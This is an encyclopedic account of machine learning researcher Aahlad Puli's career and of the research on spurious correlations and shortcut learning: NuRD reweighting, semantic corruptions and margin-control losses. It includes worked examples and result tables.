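# Aahlad Puli: career and research on machine learning that stays reliable when data change

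## Education, appointments and collaborators

Aahlad Manas Puli is a machine learning researcher who studies why predictive models fail when the data change, and how to train models that keep working. Puli received a doctorate in computer science from New York University (NYU) in 2024, advised by Rajesh Ranganath, and then became a Faculty Fellow at NYU's Center for Data Science. Much of the work uses medical data. It also draws on causal inference, the part of statistics that estimates what an action such as a treatment causes, rather than what tends to accompany it.

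Puli's doctoral dissertation, *Unlocking AI outside the training distribution* (2024), uses photographs of animals to explain the central problem. Cows mostly appear on grass and penguins mostly near snow, so a model can do well at telling them apart by relying on the ground. But it may then label a cow in a snowy field a penguin. Such a model fails at *out-of-distribution generalization*, which means predicting well on data whose statistical pattern differs from that of the training data.

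The link between grass and the label "cow" is a *spurious correlation*, a relationship between inputs and label that can change between training and use. The background is a *nuisance*, a factor whose relationship with the label varies between settings. If a model uses the grass to predict the label, the grass is a *shortcut*, a feature the model relies on even though its relationship with the label is unstable. The animal's shape is a *stable feature* because its relationship with the label stays the same across settings.

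The word "spurious" can mislead here, because grass really does predict cows in the training photographs. A model that relies on grass makes no statistical mistake on those photographs, but it can fail badly on later ones where the relationship changes. For example, in a hypothetical collection where nine in ten animals stand in their usual habitat, a model that goes by background alone gets 90% right. In a second collection where only one in ten does, the same model does far worse than a coin toss, getting 10% right.

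Puli points out that the relationship between inputs and label is fixed within any single dataset, so the first collection alone can't show that grass is a less reliable sign of a cow than hooves. Learning this requires either a second collection in which that relationship differs or outside knowledge, such as the fact that cows can walk on snow.

The same problem occurs in medicine, where it is harder to see. Hospitals follow different protocols for taking chest X-rays, and because those protocols are associated with diagnoses, image features unrelated to the lungs can predict pneumonia. Hospitals rarely record such factors, but image-recognition networks detect them easily. Puli's dissertation opens with a case in which care providers reduced deaths from sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, by 17% using a model that flagged patients at risk. Such benefits might not hold at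 another hospital or in a later year.

### Education and appointments

According to a CV from May 2025, Puli studied electrical engineering at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras from August 2010 to July 2015, in a combined bachelor's and master's program, and then did a master's in computer science at NYU's Courant Institute from September 2015 to May 2017. David Sontag and Uri Shalit advised Puli at Courant. On a personal home page, Puli credits Sontag and Shalit's Clinical Machine Learning group with an introduction to causal inference.

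Puli's early connection with Shalit lasted. They wrote the oldest paper on Puli's CV, *Removing hidden confounding by experimental grounding*, with Nathan Kallus. It appeared in 2018 at NeurIPS, one of the field's main annual conferences. A confounder is a variable that affects both a treatment and its outcome and so distorts the treatment's apparent effect. Several of Puli's later papers also address this problem. Shalit also helped organize two of the workshops described below.

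Puli spent the year between the master's and the doctorate outside research, working as a software developer in biomedical informatics at Columbia University from July 2017 to June 2018. Puli then studied for the doctorate at Courant from September 2018 to September 2024, interrupting it once for a summer internship in 2019 at Adobe Research in San Jose, the only job on the CV outside a university. There Puli worked on Bayesian attribution models for advertising, which estimate how much each advertisement contributed to a sale.

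Kyunghyun Cho, Rob Fergus, Kevin Murphy and Richard Zemel sat on Puli's doctoral committee. In the dissertation's acknowledgements, Puli calls Ranganath a mentor "over the last decade", so the two knew each other well before the doctorate. Puli also singles out Mark Goldstein, a fellow student Puli met on the first day of the programme, who became an office mate and regular co-author.

The dissertation's full title is *Unlocking AI outside the training distribution: Generalization, Causality, and Coronary Risk Modeling*. The first part covers out-of-distribution generalization, the second covers causal estimation where the usual assumptions fail, and the third covers models of coronary heart disease risk that Puli and co-authors built at two large hospital systems and then tested across them.

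Five of the six research chapters correspond to published papers with Puli as first author. The sixth, the heart disease study, was still a working paper in 2024, with Shreyas Bhave as first author. The dissertation does not include Puli's well-known research on explanations of model predictions, which appeared at NeurIPS in 2024.

Puli became a Faculty Fellow at the NYU Center for Data Science in September 2024. The CV gives the title as "Faculty Fellow/Assistant Professor" and lists the data science capstone course as Puli's teaching that autumn. In November 2025 the center's staff list, *Faculty Fellows*, included Puli and Yoav Wald, who has written papers and run workshops with Puli. Puli's profile at the center still gave the Faculty Fellow title in May 2026. In June 2026 Puli was absent from the center's *Faculty Fellow Alumni Outcomes*, a list of former fellows and their next jobs,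 but this is weak evidence that Puli was still a fellow because the center updates the list only periodically.

Puli's last confirmed post, as of May 2026, is Faculty Fellow. It is unconfirmed whether Puli still holds it in December 2026, and no later post has been found. Puli's personal home page, whose latest news item is from June 2024, still lists Puli as a final-year doctoral candidate.

### Awards

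The earliest and most modest research award Puli lists is a 2021 "Rising Star" award from the Trustworthy ML Initiative, a network for research on reliable machine learning. One of the network's original aims was to give early-career researchers a place to present their work. Its seminar page includes the abstract of Puli's talk, paired with one by Biwei Huang of Carnegie Mellon University, but does not use the title "Rising Star" for either speaker. Puli's CV also gives "Rising Star" as the name of the seminar series, so the award was probably the invitation to speak.

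Apple (2022) named Puli one of that year's fifteen Apple Scholars in AI and machine learning, under the heading "AI for Health and Wellness". Scholars receive funding during their doctorate, internship opportunities and mentoring from an Apple researcher. NYU Courant also announced the award in a brief notice, *Apple Scholars in AI/ML PhD Fellowship*. In the dissertation, Puli lists the fellowship as a source of support, along with grants from the US National Institutes of Health, the National Science Foundation and the Office of Naval Research.

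The Janet Fabri Prize followed in 2025. By the account in Puli's CV, NYU's computer science department gives it for its most outstanding dissertation.

### Workshops, talks and the NeurIPS tutorial

In 2022, Puli, Makar and colleagues counted more than fifty papers closely related to spurious correlations at just three recent conferences. They reported the count in *Spurious correlations, Invariance, and Stability (SCIS)*, the programme for a one-day workshop. They held that basic questions were still open, including how to define a spurious correlation precisely, how to evaluate a model in the presence of one, and in what situations a given method will work or fail.

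The workshop took place on 22 July 2022 at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). Its organizers wanted to bring together groups that had been working on versions of the same problem with little contact: researchers in causality, researchers in algorithmic fairness who try to keep attributes such as race from influencing predictions, and engineers who stress-test models for hidden dependencies. The organizers cited models that detect lung disease from the type of X-ray scanner, models that judge whether one sentence follows from another by counting the words they share, and genetic risk scores for breast cancer that predict poorly outside the European populations whose genes they rely on.

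Puli is listed first among the nine organizers. The others were Maggie Makar, Victor Veitch, Wald, Goldstein, Limor Gultchin, Angela Zhou, Shalit and Suchi Saria. Zemel, from the doctoral committee, was one of the invited speakers.

Seven of the nine organized a second meeting at ICML on 29 July 2023, with Claudia Shi and Amir Feder in place of Zhou and Saria. In *The Second Workshop on Spurious Correlations, Invariance and Stability*, Wald, Shi and colleagues now described the subject as a long-term effort across communities. The meeting's site, ICML's *Workshop on Spurious Correlations, Invariance, and Stability* (2023), contains a franker assessment, close to the previous year's complaint, that there was still "little consensus on best practices", on useful formal frameworks or on rigorous evaluation. A panel on "Scale, Safety and Beyond" included Adam Gleave of the research organization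 FAR AI, Samuel Bowman of NYU and the AI company Anthropic, Makar, and Zachary Lipton.

Puli also had a poster there in his own field, with Nihal Murali, Ke Yu, Ranganath and Kayhan Batmanghelich, on how shortcut learning looks over the course of a model's training. The five also published a paper on spurious features and training dynamics in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* that year.

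In December 2024 Wald, Puli and Makar taught a tutorial at NeurIPS called *Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. The conference had received 57 tutorial proposals, roughly half of them about large language models, the systems behind chatbots. The tutorial's abstract gives two examples that were already familiar. Image models classified X-rays of COVID-19 patients partly by shoulder height, which depended on the scanning techniques used early in the pandemic. Language models relied on misleading patterns of syntax when judging whether one statement implies another, and this weakness persisted as the models grew.

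The second case matters more because it is evidence against the hope that scale alone will remove shortcuts. The presenters planned to place existing research in one formal framework, review the available benchmarks, recommend practices and end with a segment and a panel on large models. Puli, Wald and Makar wrote the abstract jointly, and it does not distinguish their individual views.

The seminar talks are a better guide to what Puli argued alone. In *Predictive Modeling in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations*, a talk at NYU on 1 December 2021, Puli presented nuisance-randomized distillation, a training method for cases where the modeller already knows what the misleading factor is. The partly mathematical claim was that, under stated conditions, only some ways of representing the inputs guarantee better-than-chance prediction however that factor behaves. In October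 2023, Puli gave a lunch seminar at the Center for Data Science, "Don't blame Dataset Shift!", on how the training procedure itself contributes to shortcut learning. A talk the same month at the annual meeting of INFORMS, the operations research society, covered out-of-distribution generalization in health.

Puli's CV does not list a later event, a workshop at the International Conference on Learning Representations. Asadollahzadeh, Ghaznavi and colleagues name Puli as one of its ten organizers in *Workshop on Spurious Correlation and Shortcut Learning*. It was held in Singapore on 28 April 2025, according to SCSL Workshop's *Workshop on Spurious Correlation and Shortcut Learning* (2025). The organizers attributed shortcuts to the statistical nature of learning algorithms and to biases that enter through data preparation, model architecture and optimization. Puli had already blamed optimization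 for much of the problem in a 2023 seminar.

### Collaborations outside the main papers

Puli's CV lists eighteen papers. Ranganath co-wrote all but one, the 2018 paper with Kallus and Shalit. Puli is listed first on six, and the other twelve cover a wider range of subjects than the dissertation.

*X-CAL* concerns calibration in survival analysis, which predicts how long it will be until an event such as a death or a relapse, often from records of patients who had not yet had the event when the records stopped. Predictions are calibrated if, for example, about 20% of patients with a predicted five-year risk of 20% have the event within five years. *DIET* is a test of conditional independence, which checks whether one variable still carries information about another once a third is known. *Symile* is a method for learning from any number of data types at once. The particle physics paper is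 about anomaly detection, which means picking out events that do not look like the known background. The diabetes paper uses electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity, to assess new cases of diabetes, which doctors normally diagnose with blood tests.

| Subject | Paper | Published | Authors, in order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival analysis | *X-CAL* | NeurIPS, 2020 | Goldstein, Han, Puli, Perotte, Ranganath |
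| Independence testing | *DIET* | AISTATS, 2023 | Sudarshan, Puli, Tansey, Ranganath |
| Diabetes and electrocardiograms | *New-Onset Diabetes Assessment Using Artificial Intelligence-Enhanced Electrocardiography* | *Heart Rhythm*, 2023 | Jankelson, Jethani, Puli, Zhang, Garber, Aphinyanaphongs, Ranganath |
| Particle physics | *Robust Anomaly Detection for Particle Physics Using Multi-Background Representation Learning* | *Machine Learning: Science and Technology*, 2024 | Gandrakota, Zhang, Puli, Cranmer, Ngadiuba, Ranganath, Tran |
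| Several kinds of data | *Contrasting with Symile* | NeurIPS, 2024 | Saporta, Puli, Goldstein, Ranganath |

An asterisk, the usual sign of equal contribution, marks Puli's name and the names before it on *X-CAL* and *DIET*. Two other collaborations are closer to Puli's main research. With Wouter van Amsterdam and others, Puli published a 2022 study in *Scientific Reports* on estimating treatment effects for individual patients with stage III lung cancer when some confounders are unobserved. In 2023, Rhys Compton, Lily Zhang, Puli and Ranganath reported that adding a data set can make a model worse by introducing a spurious correlation. This result runs against ordinary practice in machine learning, where more data is nearly always welcome.

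## Predicting without a known misleading feature

*Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations* (2021) describes nuisance-randomized distillation (NuRD), the method for known nuisances that Puli presented at NYU in December 2021. Puli wrote the paper with Lily Zhang, Eric Oermann and Ranganath, and it appeared at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2022.

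### Balancing the data

NuRD starts from an assumption about what can change between training and use. Write y for the label, z for the nuisance and x for the input, such as a photograph. Every setting the model might meet then has the form

p(y) × q(z | y) × p(x | y, z)

The first factor is how common each label is, the second is how often each value of the nuisance occurs with each label, and the third is how the label and nuisance together produce the input. Only the second factor differs between settings. Puli and co-authors call the set of all distributions that differ only in this way a nuisance-varying family. Cows may stand on grass more often in one member of the family than in another, but a cow on grass looks the same in both.

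In the *nuisance-randomized distribution*, label and nuisance are independent, so a cow is as likely as a penguin to appear on grass, and the background alone does not help predict the animal. Photographs from this distribution are not available, but weighting the training data can simulate it. Each example gets the weight p(y)/p(y | z), the overall frequency of its label divided by the label's frequency among examples with the same nuisance value.

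Suppose half of 1,000 photographs show cows and half show penguins, and the background matches the animal 90% of the time. A matching photograph gets a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and a mismatched one gets 0.5/0.1, or 5.

| Group | Photographs | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cows on grass | 450 | 0.56 | 250 |
| Cows on snow | 50 | 5 | 250 |
| Penguins on snow | 450 | 0.56 | 250 |
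| Penguins on grass | 50 | 5 | 250 |

Counting is impossible when the nuisance is as complicated as a strip of pixels, so NuRD trains a neural network to predict the label from the nuisance and uses its probabilities to compute the weights. A large network can memorize its training examples and assign a probability of 1 to every correct label, which makes all the weights equal and removes the balancing. To prevent this, the authors split the data into parts and compute the weights for each part with a network that wasn't trained on it.

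### Why balancing is sometimes not enough

Balancing removes the value of anything that depends on the nuisance alone. Inputs that mix nuisance and label are harder, and the paper has a small example with normal distributions in which they defeat balancing. The label y is now a number with mean 0 and variance 1. The nuisance z equals a times y, plus noise with variance 0.5, and a differs between members of the family. The model has two inputs:

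x₁ = y − z + noise (variance 1.5)

x₂ = y + z + noise (variance 0.5)

Suppose a = 1 in training. Then z roughly equals y, which cancels the label out of x₁ and doubles it in x₂, so the trained model relies mainly on x₂. When a = −1, the label cancels out of x₂ instead, and the model does worse than one that ignores its inputs and predicts from the label's overall distribution.

Balancing corresponds to a = 0. Both inputs then rise with the label, and the best predictor adds them with weights of about 0.26 on x₁ and 0.43 on x₂, the less noisy input. Because the weights differ, the nuisance z does not cancel, and the prediction is about 0.70y + 0.17z plus noise. This does no harm while z is unrelated to y. But when a = −5, z is about −5y and the prediction is about −0.17y, which on average has the wrong sign.

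The paper's appendix states that the balanced model does worse than a prediction that ignores the inputs whenever a is below −1 or above 5. The derivation treats the noise in the two inputs as independent, although both contain the same z. With this corrected, the balanced model does worse only when a is below about −2.1 or above about 5.6.

A sign of this problem is that knowing z would improve the prediction even when both inputs are known. An *uncorrelating representation* is a summary r(x) of the input such that, under the nuisance-randomized distribution, z adds no information about y once r(x) is known. The sum x₁ + x₂ qualifies because z cancels, leaving 2y plus noise. Predicting from the sum cuts the average squared error from 1 to one third, whatever the value of a.

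NuRD's second step, distillation, searches for such a summary. One network turns x into r(x), and training on the weighted data maximizes

average log p(y | r(x)) − λ × I([y, r(x)]; z)

The first term rewards accurate prediction. I is mutual information, which measures dependence and is zero when the nuisance is independent of the label and summary taken together. λ is the weight on this penalty. To estimate I, a second network is trained to distinguish real combinations of label, summary and nuisance from fake ones, in which the nuisance comes from another example. If the network can't tell them apart, little dependence remains.

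This penalty is stricter than the definition of an uncorrelating representation because it also requires r(x) to be independent of z. Puli and co-authors chose it because training with the looser penalty can get stuck on summaries of the nuisance alone, such as "there is snow", which satisfy the definition but do not help predict the label. They also proved that the stricter penalty can reduce accuracy. In their counterexample, one input agrees with the label 90% of the time when the nuisance is negative and is no better than chance otherwise. The best predictor uses that input only when the nuisance is negative, which the penalty rules out.

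### What the guarantee covers

In the theory, a model's score is the average logarithm of the probability it puts on the true label. A model that predicts from an uncorrelating representation, fitted to the nuisance-randomized distribution, scores at least as well as ignoring the inputs on every member of the family. An uncorrelating representation may make all the others redundant, as a cut-out of the whole animal would its horns or its outline. If such a representation exists, it scores best among uncorrelating representations on every member. It also carries the most information about the label in the balanced data, which is why distillation selects for that information.

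The proof assumes that p(y) and p(x | y, z) stay fixed and that every value of the nuisance can occur with every label. If the label frequencies change and the new ones are known, a further weighting can correct for the change. The condition on the nuisance is harder to do without, because reweighting can't add combinations that are missing from the data, such as cows on snow. NuRD needs the nuisance only during training.

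The guaranteed minimum is also so low that a useless model can meet it. It applies to the exact nuisance-randomized distribution, but in practice a network estimates the weights. Experiments are therefore needed to determine how well NuRD works.

### Birds and X-rays

The baseline was the usual training method, gradient-based minimization of cross-entropy loss (a penalty for putting low probability on the correct label), which Puli and co-authors later called *default-ERM*. In all three image experiments, 90% of training examples had the same relationship between nuisance and label, and that relationship was reversed in the test data.

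*Waterbirds* is a standard set of pictures of water birds and land birds in which the background is the nuisance. Separating the birds from the background would take manual work, so the authors used only the 14-pixel border around the central 196-by-196 square of each picture. For the pneumonia experiment, they mixed two collections of chest X-rays, MIMIC and CheXpert. In the training data, 90% of the pneumonia images came from MIMIC and 90% of the healthy ones came from CheXpert. They again used the border as the nuisance, this time four pixels wide on images shrunk to 32 by 32, because those pixels lie outside the lungs but still carry traces of the scanner. The third experiment used handwritten digits with misleading colors.

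| Task | Default-ERM, data like training | Default-ERM, reversed | NuRD, data like training | NuRD, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored digits | 90% | 10% | 75% | 75% |
| Waterbirds | 91% | 66% | 85% | 83% |
| Pneumonia | 89% | 37% | 75% | 61% |

On the digits, no model can exceed 75% accuracy without using color. On Waterbirds, a model trained on truly balanced pictures got 90%, so NuRD recovered most of the lost accuracy by using a strip of the pictures' border. NuRD loses some accuracy on data like the training data, as any method that gives up the shortcut should.

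The pneumonia result is the weakest of the three. Random guessing would be 50% accurate, and Puli and colleagues wrote that both methods were too inaccurate for clinical use. In the follow-up paper, Puli and a partly different group of co-authors switched to detecting an enlarged heart because pneumonia detection performed poorly even when the nuisance was known.

The paper also reports results for a variant that generates new images with random pairings of label and nuisance. This variant reached only 41% on pneumonia, and on Waterbirds it produced classifiers no better than chance.

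The experiments compared NuRD only with default-ERM. Puli and co-authors argued that existing alternatives needed several training environments or a nuisance with few possible values, and a border of pixels meets neither condition. That is fair for the border, but Waterbirds also has simple background labels that some of those methods could have used. The experiments therefore show that NuRD outperforms a method that ignores the nuisance, but not how it compares with others that address it. A complete reversal is also an extreme test. In the dissertation, Puli varied the size of the shift and found that default-ERM's accuracy fell quickly as the test data moved away from the training data, while NuRD's did not.

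### Why training data alone cannot settle it

NuRD depends on someone naming the nuisance. Puli, Nitish Joshi, Wald, He He and Ranganath proved in *Nuisances via Negativa* (2022) that some outside knowledge of this kind is unavoidable. The paper appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2024.

The proof uses two inputs and a label, each either +1 or −1. In the training data, each input agrees with the label 90% of the time. In one possible world, the first input is the stable feature and the second is the nuisance, and in another the roles are swapped. Both worlds produce exactly the same training data.

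The authors checked all sixteen possible rules for predicting the label from two such inputs. In the first world, the only rule that beats chance on every member of the family is copying the first input, which is right 90% of the time. In the second world, the same rule can be wrong every time. So whatever rule an algorithm learns from the training data, it fails to beat a coin toss in at least one world, even though a rule with 90% accuracy exists there.

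This worst-case result does not rule out success on ordinary photographs, where an algorithm might use a good guess about how shapes and backgrounds differ. But that guess is itself an assumption from outside the data, and the theorem shows that some such assumption is necessary.

### Corrupting the meaning

The paper proposes using knowledge of the stable features in place of knowledge of the nuisance. People often can't list what might mislead a model, but they do know that an animal's shape or the order of words in a sentence matters. A *semantic corruption* is a change to the input that destroys this meaningful content. If a model can still predict the label from a corrupted input, it must be using something else, which the paper takes to be the nuisance.

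The authors shuffled square patches of a picture to break up shapes. They also masked its center, filtered out its low frequencies, or blanked its brightest pixels. Their text task was language inference, judging whether one sentence (the hypothesis) follows from another (the premise). For this task, they shuffled words or short runs of words, or removed the premise.

A model trained on the corrupted inputs, called a biased model, then guides a second model trained on the intact ones. In NuRD, the biased model's probabilities replace p(y | z) in the weights, so examples whose corrupted input predicts the wrong label get more weight. The authors proved that if the biased model's predictions are close to those of a model given the true nuisance, the weighted data are close to the nuisance-randomized distribution. However, nobody can measure how close they are without nuisance labels.

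This version of NuRD omits the penalty from the distillation step. Balancing is enough because the paper assumes that the stable features can be determined exactly from the input, which rules out noisy mixtures like x₁ and x₂ above. The corruptions therefore extend NuRD to unnamed nuisances, but under a more restrictive assumption about the inputs.

The authors also combined corruptions with three methods that other researchers had devised. Just Train Twice (JTT) trains one model, then gives the examples it gets wrong extra weight when training a second. It assumes that the first model's mistakes come from relying on the nuisance. Product of experts (POE) combines the predictions of a biased model and a main model during training, so that the main model learns mainly from the examples the biased one gets wrong. Debiased focal loss (DFL) similarly reduces the weight of examples that the biased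 model gets right.

In the table, "original method" means NuRD, POE or DFL with the nuisance known, and JTT without corruptions. The JTT figures are accuracy on the subgroup where the model does worst (worst-group accuracy), and the others are average accuracy. Waterbirds appears twice because the two methods used different versions of the data.

| Task | Method | Default-ERM | Original method | Best corruption |
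|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | NuRD | 68.0% | 87.2% | 86.9% (three corruptions tied) |
| Enlarged heart | NuRD | 65.3% | 81.7% | 78.7% (masked center) |
| Waterbirds | JTT | 72.0% | 86.5% | 89.0% (shuffled patches) |
| Language inference | POE | 63.6% | 66.3% | 66.7% (shuffled words) |
| Language inference | DFL | 63.6% | 69.3% | 68.4% (shuffled words) |
| Language inference | JTT | 67.9% | 71.3% | 74.3% (shuffled words) |

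The image results are strong. On Waterbirds, using corruptions worked nearly as well as using the known background. On X-rays, masking the center closed 82% of the gap between default-ERM and NuRD with the hospital known. On language, POE and DFL gained only a few points on a test set built to catch models that rely on overlap between the two sentences. JTT improved the worst group's accuracy on language but lowered average accuracy from default-ERM's 82.4% to 79.7%.

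NuRD reached 82.0% on Waterbirds with random noise added to the pictures, which complicates the explanation because the noise was meant as an ordinary alteration for comparison. But JTT scored 71% with the same noise, below default-ERM, so noise is not a general substitute for a designed corruption.

### Choosing the wrong nuisance or corruption

A corruption can fail by destroying the nuisance along with the meaning, which leaves the biased model nothing to learn. Shuffling can do this to a nuisance that has a shape of its own, such as a dog that often appears beside cows. At the extreme, the biased model predicts at chance, and NuRD, POE and DFL become no more robust than default-ERM. It is worse if the corruption leaves meaning behind, because the biased model then learns real signal and the second model learns to avoid it. For example, shuffling patches preserves a small beak, and shuffling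 single words preserves what each word means.

Puli and colleagues discuss these cases and suggest choosing the type and strength of corruption by performance on validation data. In the experiments, JTT used validation data with group labels, while POE and DFL used 1,000 examples from the training portion of the same benchmark on which they were tested. The corruptions removed the need for nuisance labels in training, but someone still had to know enough about the likely shift to build a suitable validation set.

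NuRD has a similar weakness in its choice of nuisance. An image's border works only if it reflects the background or scanner and contains nothing useful about the label. Some factors are both misleading and informative. *Meta Learning not to Learn* (2025), which discusses NuRD directly, gives the example of age in medical prognosis, which varies between patient groups but also has a real biological effect. According to that paper, reweighting works when the nuisance has no causal link to the outcome. Where the two are mixed, reweighting alone still performs poorly, because the model can infer the nuisance from its other information and use it. The 2021 paper's own example shows the same problem, and the criticism applies more strongly to the corruption version, which has no distillation penalty.

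*Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (September 2026) criticizes methods for reducing shortcuts as highly sensitive to the strength of their penalties. In NuRD, Puli and co-authors set this strength, λ, to 1 in every experiment. The 2026 paper's own method adjusts a model's predicted probabilities separately for patients with and without the shortcut, without changing the model's internal representation. The test case was collapsed lungs on chest X-rays, where models often detect the drain that doctors insert as treatment. The adjustment beat all the paper's baselines by large margins, but it too requires someone to identify the drain as the shortcut.

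Much other recent work tries to avoid naming the nuisance because, as *Let Samples Speak* (2025) explains, such factors are hard to foresee before training. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) finds hidden subgroups without group labels in training, and on Waterbirds it matched or narrowly beat methods that use such labels for validation. For text, *UNMASK* (2026) works without human annotation. It searches for candidate shortcuts, tests whether they affect the classifier, and builds balanced groups from those that do.

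These methods are consistent with the theorem because they add their own assumptions. *Let Samples Speak*, for instance, assumes that the misleading attribute is unrelated to the label in the true population and that biased sampling created the link. *Let Samples Sing in Chorus* (2026) warns that a bias pattern estimated only from a model's own features may mix the spurious split with real variation in meaning. A corruption that leaves some of the animal intact carries the same risk.

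## Shortcuts from the training loss and from hospital data

Training data alone can't be used to distinguish a shortcut from a stable feature when both predict the label equally well, but in many tasks the stable feature predicts it better. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, models learn to tell blond hair from other hair. The hair determines the label, and the person's gender, the shortcut, adds no information. A model could bring its training loss close to zero using hair alone, yet default-ERM produces models that rely on gender. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) traces this reliance to the training procedure.

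### Why training favors the shortcut

Their argument uses a deliberately simple task. The label y is +1 or −1, and the shortcut z agrees with it 90% of the time in training. The model receives the list of numbers

x = [Bz, y, noise]

The first number is the shortcut multiplied by a constant B, which makes it large and quick to learn. The second is the label itself, so a model could predict perfectly from this stable feature alone. The rest are random numbers unrelated to the label.

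With B = 10 and 300 numbers per sample, a linear model, which predicts from a weighted sum of its inputs, got all 1,000 training samples right. Its training loss had fallen to about a billionth, so training had not got stuck. But its accuracy was below 40% on test data where the shortcut agreed with the label only 10% of the time. The model was right on about 90% of the test samples where the shortcut agreed with the label, but on only about 30% of the others. It had used the shortcut for most of the training samples and memorized the noise in the rest.

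The explanation depends on the *margin*, the label times the model's output. A positive margin means the prediction is correct, and a larger positive margin means it is more confident. With two classes, cross-entropy loss is log(1 + e^(−margin)), which keeps falling as the margin grows and never reaches zero. Training therefore keeps enlarging the weights even after every prediction is correct. Daniel Soudry and colleagues had shown in 2018 that the weights of a linear model then approach the direction of the *max-margin* solution. This solution is the set of weights with the smallest norm (the square root of the sum of the squared weights) that gives every training sample a margin of at least 1.

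A model can sometimes reach those margins with a smaller weight norm by using the shortcut and the noise than by using the stable feature alone. Suppose B = 10, there are about 900 noise dimensions, and the shortcut misleads on 10 of 1,000 samples. Using the stable feature alone takes a weight of 1, so the norm is 1. A weight of 0.3 on the shortcut instead adds 3 to the margin where the shortcut is right and subtracts 3 where it is wrong. Small weights on the noise then raise the margins of the ten misleading samples to the required level.

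| Training samples | Margin from shortcut | Margin from noise | Total margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 990 where the shortcut is right | +3 | Random, typically within 0.5 of zero | Lowest is about 1.3 |
| 10 where it is wrong | −3 | About +5 | About 2 |

These noise weights are a scaled-down sum of the ten misleading samples' noise, each multiplied by its sample's label. Each of the ten samples matches this sum strongly because its own noise is part of it, while the other 990 match it only by chance. The noise weights have a norm of about 0.53, which brings the total norm to about 0.61, well below 1, so the stable feature alone can't be the max-margin solution.

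The paper's first theorem makes a stronger comparison, between the max-margin solution and every linear classifier that relies on the stable feature at least as much as on the shortcut. The max-margin solution almost always relies more on the shortcut than on the stable feature if the shortcut misleads on fewer than a tenth of the training samples, there are enough noise dimensions to memorize those samples, and B is large enough. Such a model is right at most half the time on new samples where the shortcut misleads. The experiment is a borderline case because its shortcut misled on about a tenth of the training samples.

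Other researchers had pointed to overparameterization, having more weights than training samples, as a cause of shortcut learning. A corollary shows that plain logistic regression can learn shortcuts even when the model has fewer weights than samples, as in the example above.

### Making the margins equal

The second theorem concerns classifiers that give every training sample the same margin. If such a classifier has fewer weights than there are samples, it must use only the stable feature. Each sample gives one equation for the weights. Because there are more equations than unknowns and the equations contain random noise, the only solution puts all the weight on y.

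Puli and colleagues therefore propose *margin control* (MARG-CTRL), a group of losses that fall as the margin grows up to some point and then rise. The simplest is

log(1 + e^(−m)) + λm²

where m is the margin and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With λ = 0.1, the loss is lowest at a margin of about 1.2, so training pulls every sample towards that value. Relying on the shortcut pushes the margins of the two groups apart, which now raises the loss. Mohammad Pezeshki and colleagues had introduced this penalty in 2021 as spectral decoupling (SD), with a different justification. The other three losses are marg-log, which uses a gentler penalty, and σ-damp and σ-stitch, which alter large outputs before they enter the usual loss.

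The authors tested all four on CelebA, Waterbirds and CivilComments, a set of online comments that models classify as toxic or not. In CivilComments, the shortcut is any mention of certain demographic groups. The baselines were default-ERM, JTT and Correct-n-Contrast (CNC), another two-stage method. CNC uses its first model to infer each example's shortcut, then trains its second model to represent examples with the same label similarly even when their inferred shortcuts differ.

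The table gives worst-group accuracy. "With" means the researchers used shortcut labels on the validation data to choose settings and decide when to stop training. "Without" means they had only the ordinary labels.

| Method | CelebA, with | CelebA, without | Waterbirds, with | Waterbirds, without | CivilComments, with | CivilComments, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default-ERM | 72.8% | 57.5% | 70.8% | 69.1% | 60.1% | 60.7% |
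| CNC | 81.1% | 67.8% | 68.0% | 60.0% | 68.8% | 61.4% |
| JTT | 75.2% | 53.3% | 71.7% | 71.7% | 69.9% | 53.4% |
| marg-log | 82.8% | 74.2% | 78.2% | 77.9% | 68.4% | 66.8% |
| σ-damp | 79.4% | 70.8% | 78.6% | 74.8% | 69.6% | 65.6% |
| SD | 81.4% | 70.3% | 80.5% | 78.7% | 69.9% | 67.8% |
| σ-stitch | 81.1% | 76.7% | 75.9% | 74.5% | 67.8% | 66.0% |

Every margin-control loss beat default-ERM throughout. When shortcut labels were used for validation, their lead over the two-stage methods is clear only on Waterbirds, where the baselines look weak. In *Nuisances via Negativa*, Puli and a partly different group reported 86.5% for ordinary JTT on Waterbirds, higher than any margin-control result here. Default-ERM scored about the same in both papers, so the gap between the JTT scores probably comes from tuning. In the margin-control paper, Puli and his coauthors say that CNC's published Waterbirds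 result depends on an unusually strong penalty on large weights in the first model.

Shortcut labels are often unavailable, so the results without them are more persuasive. All four losses beat every baseline on all three datasets, while JTT and CNC sometimes did worse than default-ERM, though each accuracy figure is an average of only two runs. Margin control was also faster than JTT and CNC. On CelebA, one pass through the data took about 20 minutes, as with default-ERM, compared with 80 for JTT and 180 for CNC.

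The theory covers much less than the experiments. It assumes a linear model and a perfect stable feature, which CivilComments may lack because some of its labels are ambiguous. The networks in the experiments also have more weights than training samples. In that case, many solutions can give equal margins, and the second theorem no longer guarantees that the model uses the stable feature.

### Later work on the margin explanation

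Puli and colleagues also used margins to explain why default-ERM improves with some training settings. On CelebA, its worst-group accuracy varied by more than 20 points depending on the learning rate (the size of each training step) and weight decay (a penalty on large weights). They suggested that high values of both keep margins from growing, much as margin control does.

Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, confirmed across many datasets and types of network that large learning rates reduce reliance on shortcuts. But their results did not fit the margin explanation. If large learning rates even out the margins, they should also make the average loss on examples where the shortcut helps more similar to the average loss on examples where it misleads. On two sets of altered digit images,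 small learning rates brought these losses closer together instead, slightly in one case and by a factor of more than 1,000 in the other.

They give nearly the opposite explanation. Large steps make the model's outputs grow quickly, so the model becomes confidently wrong on examples where the shortcut misleads. Those examples then dominate the loss and push the model away from the shortcut. This is evidence against Puli and co-authors' account of learning rates, but it does not affect their results for margin control.

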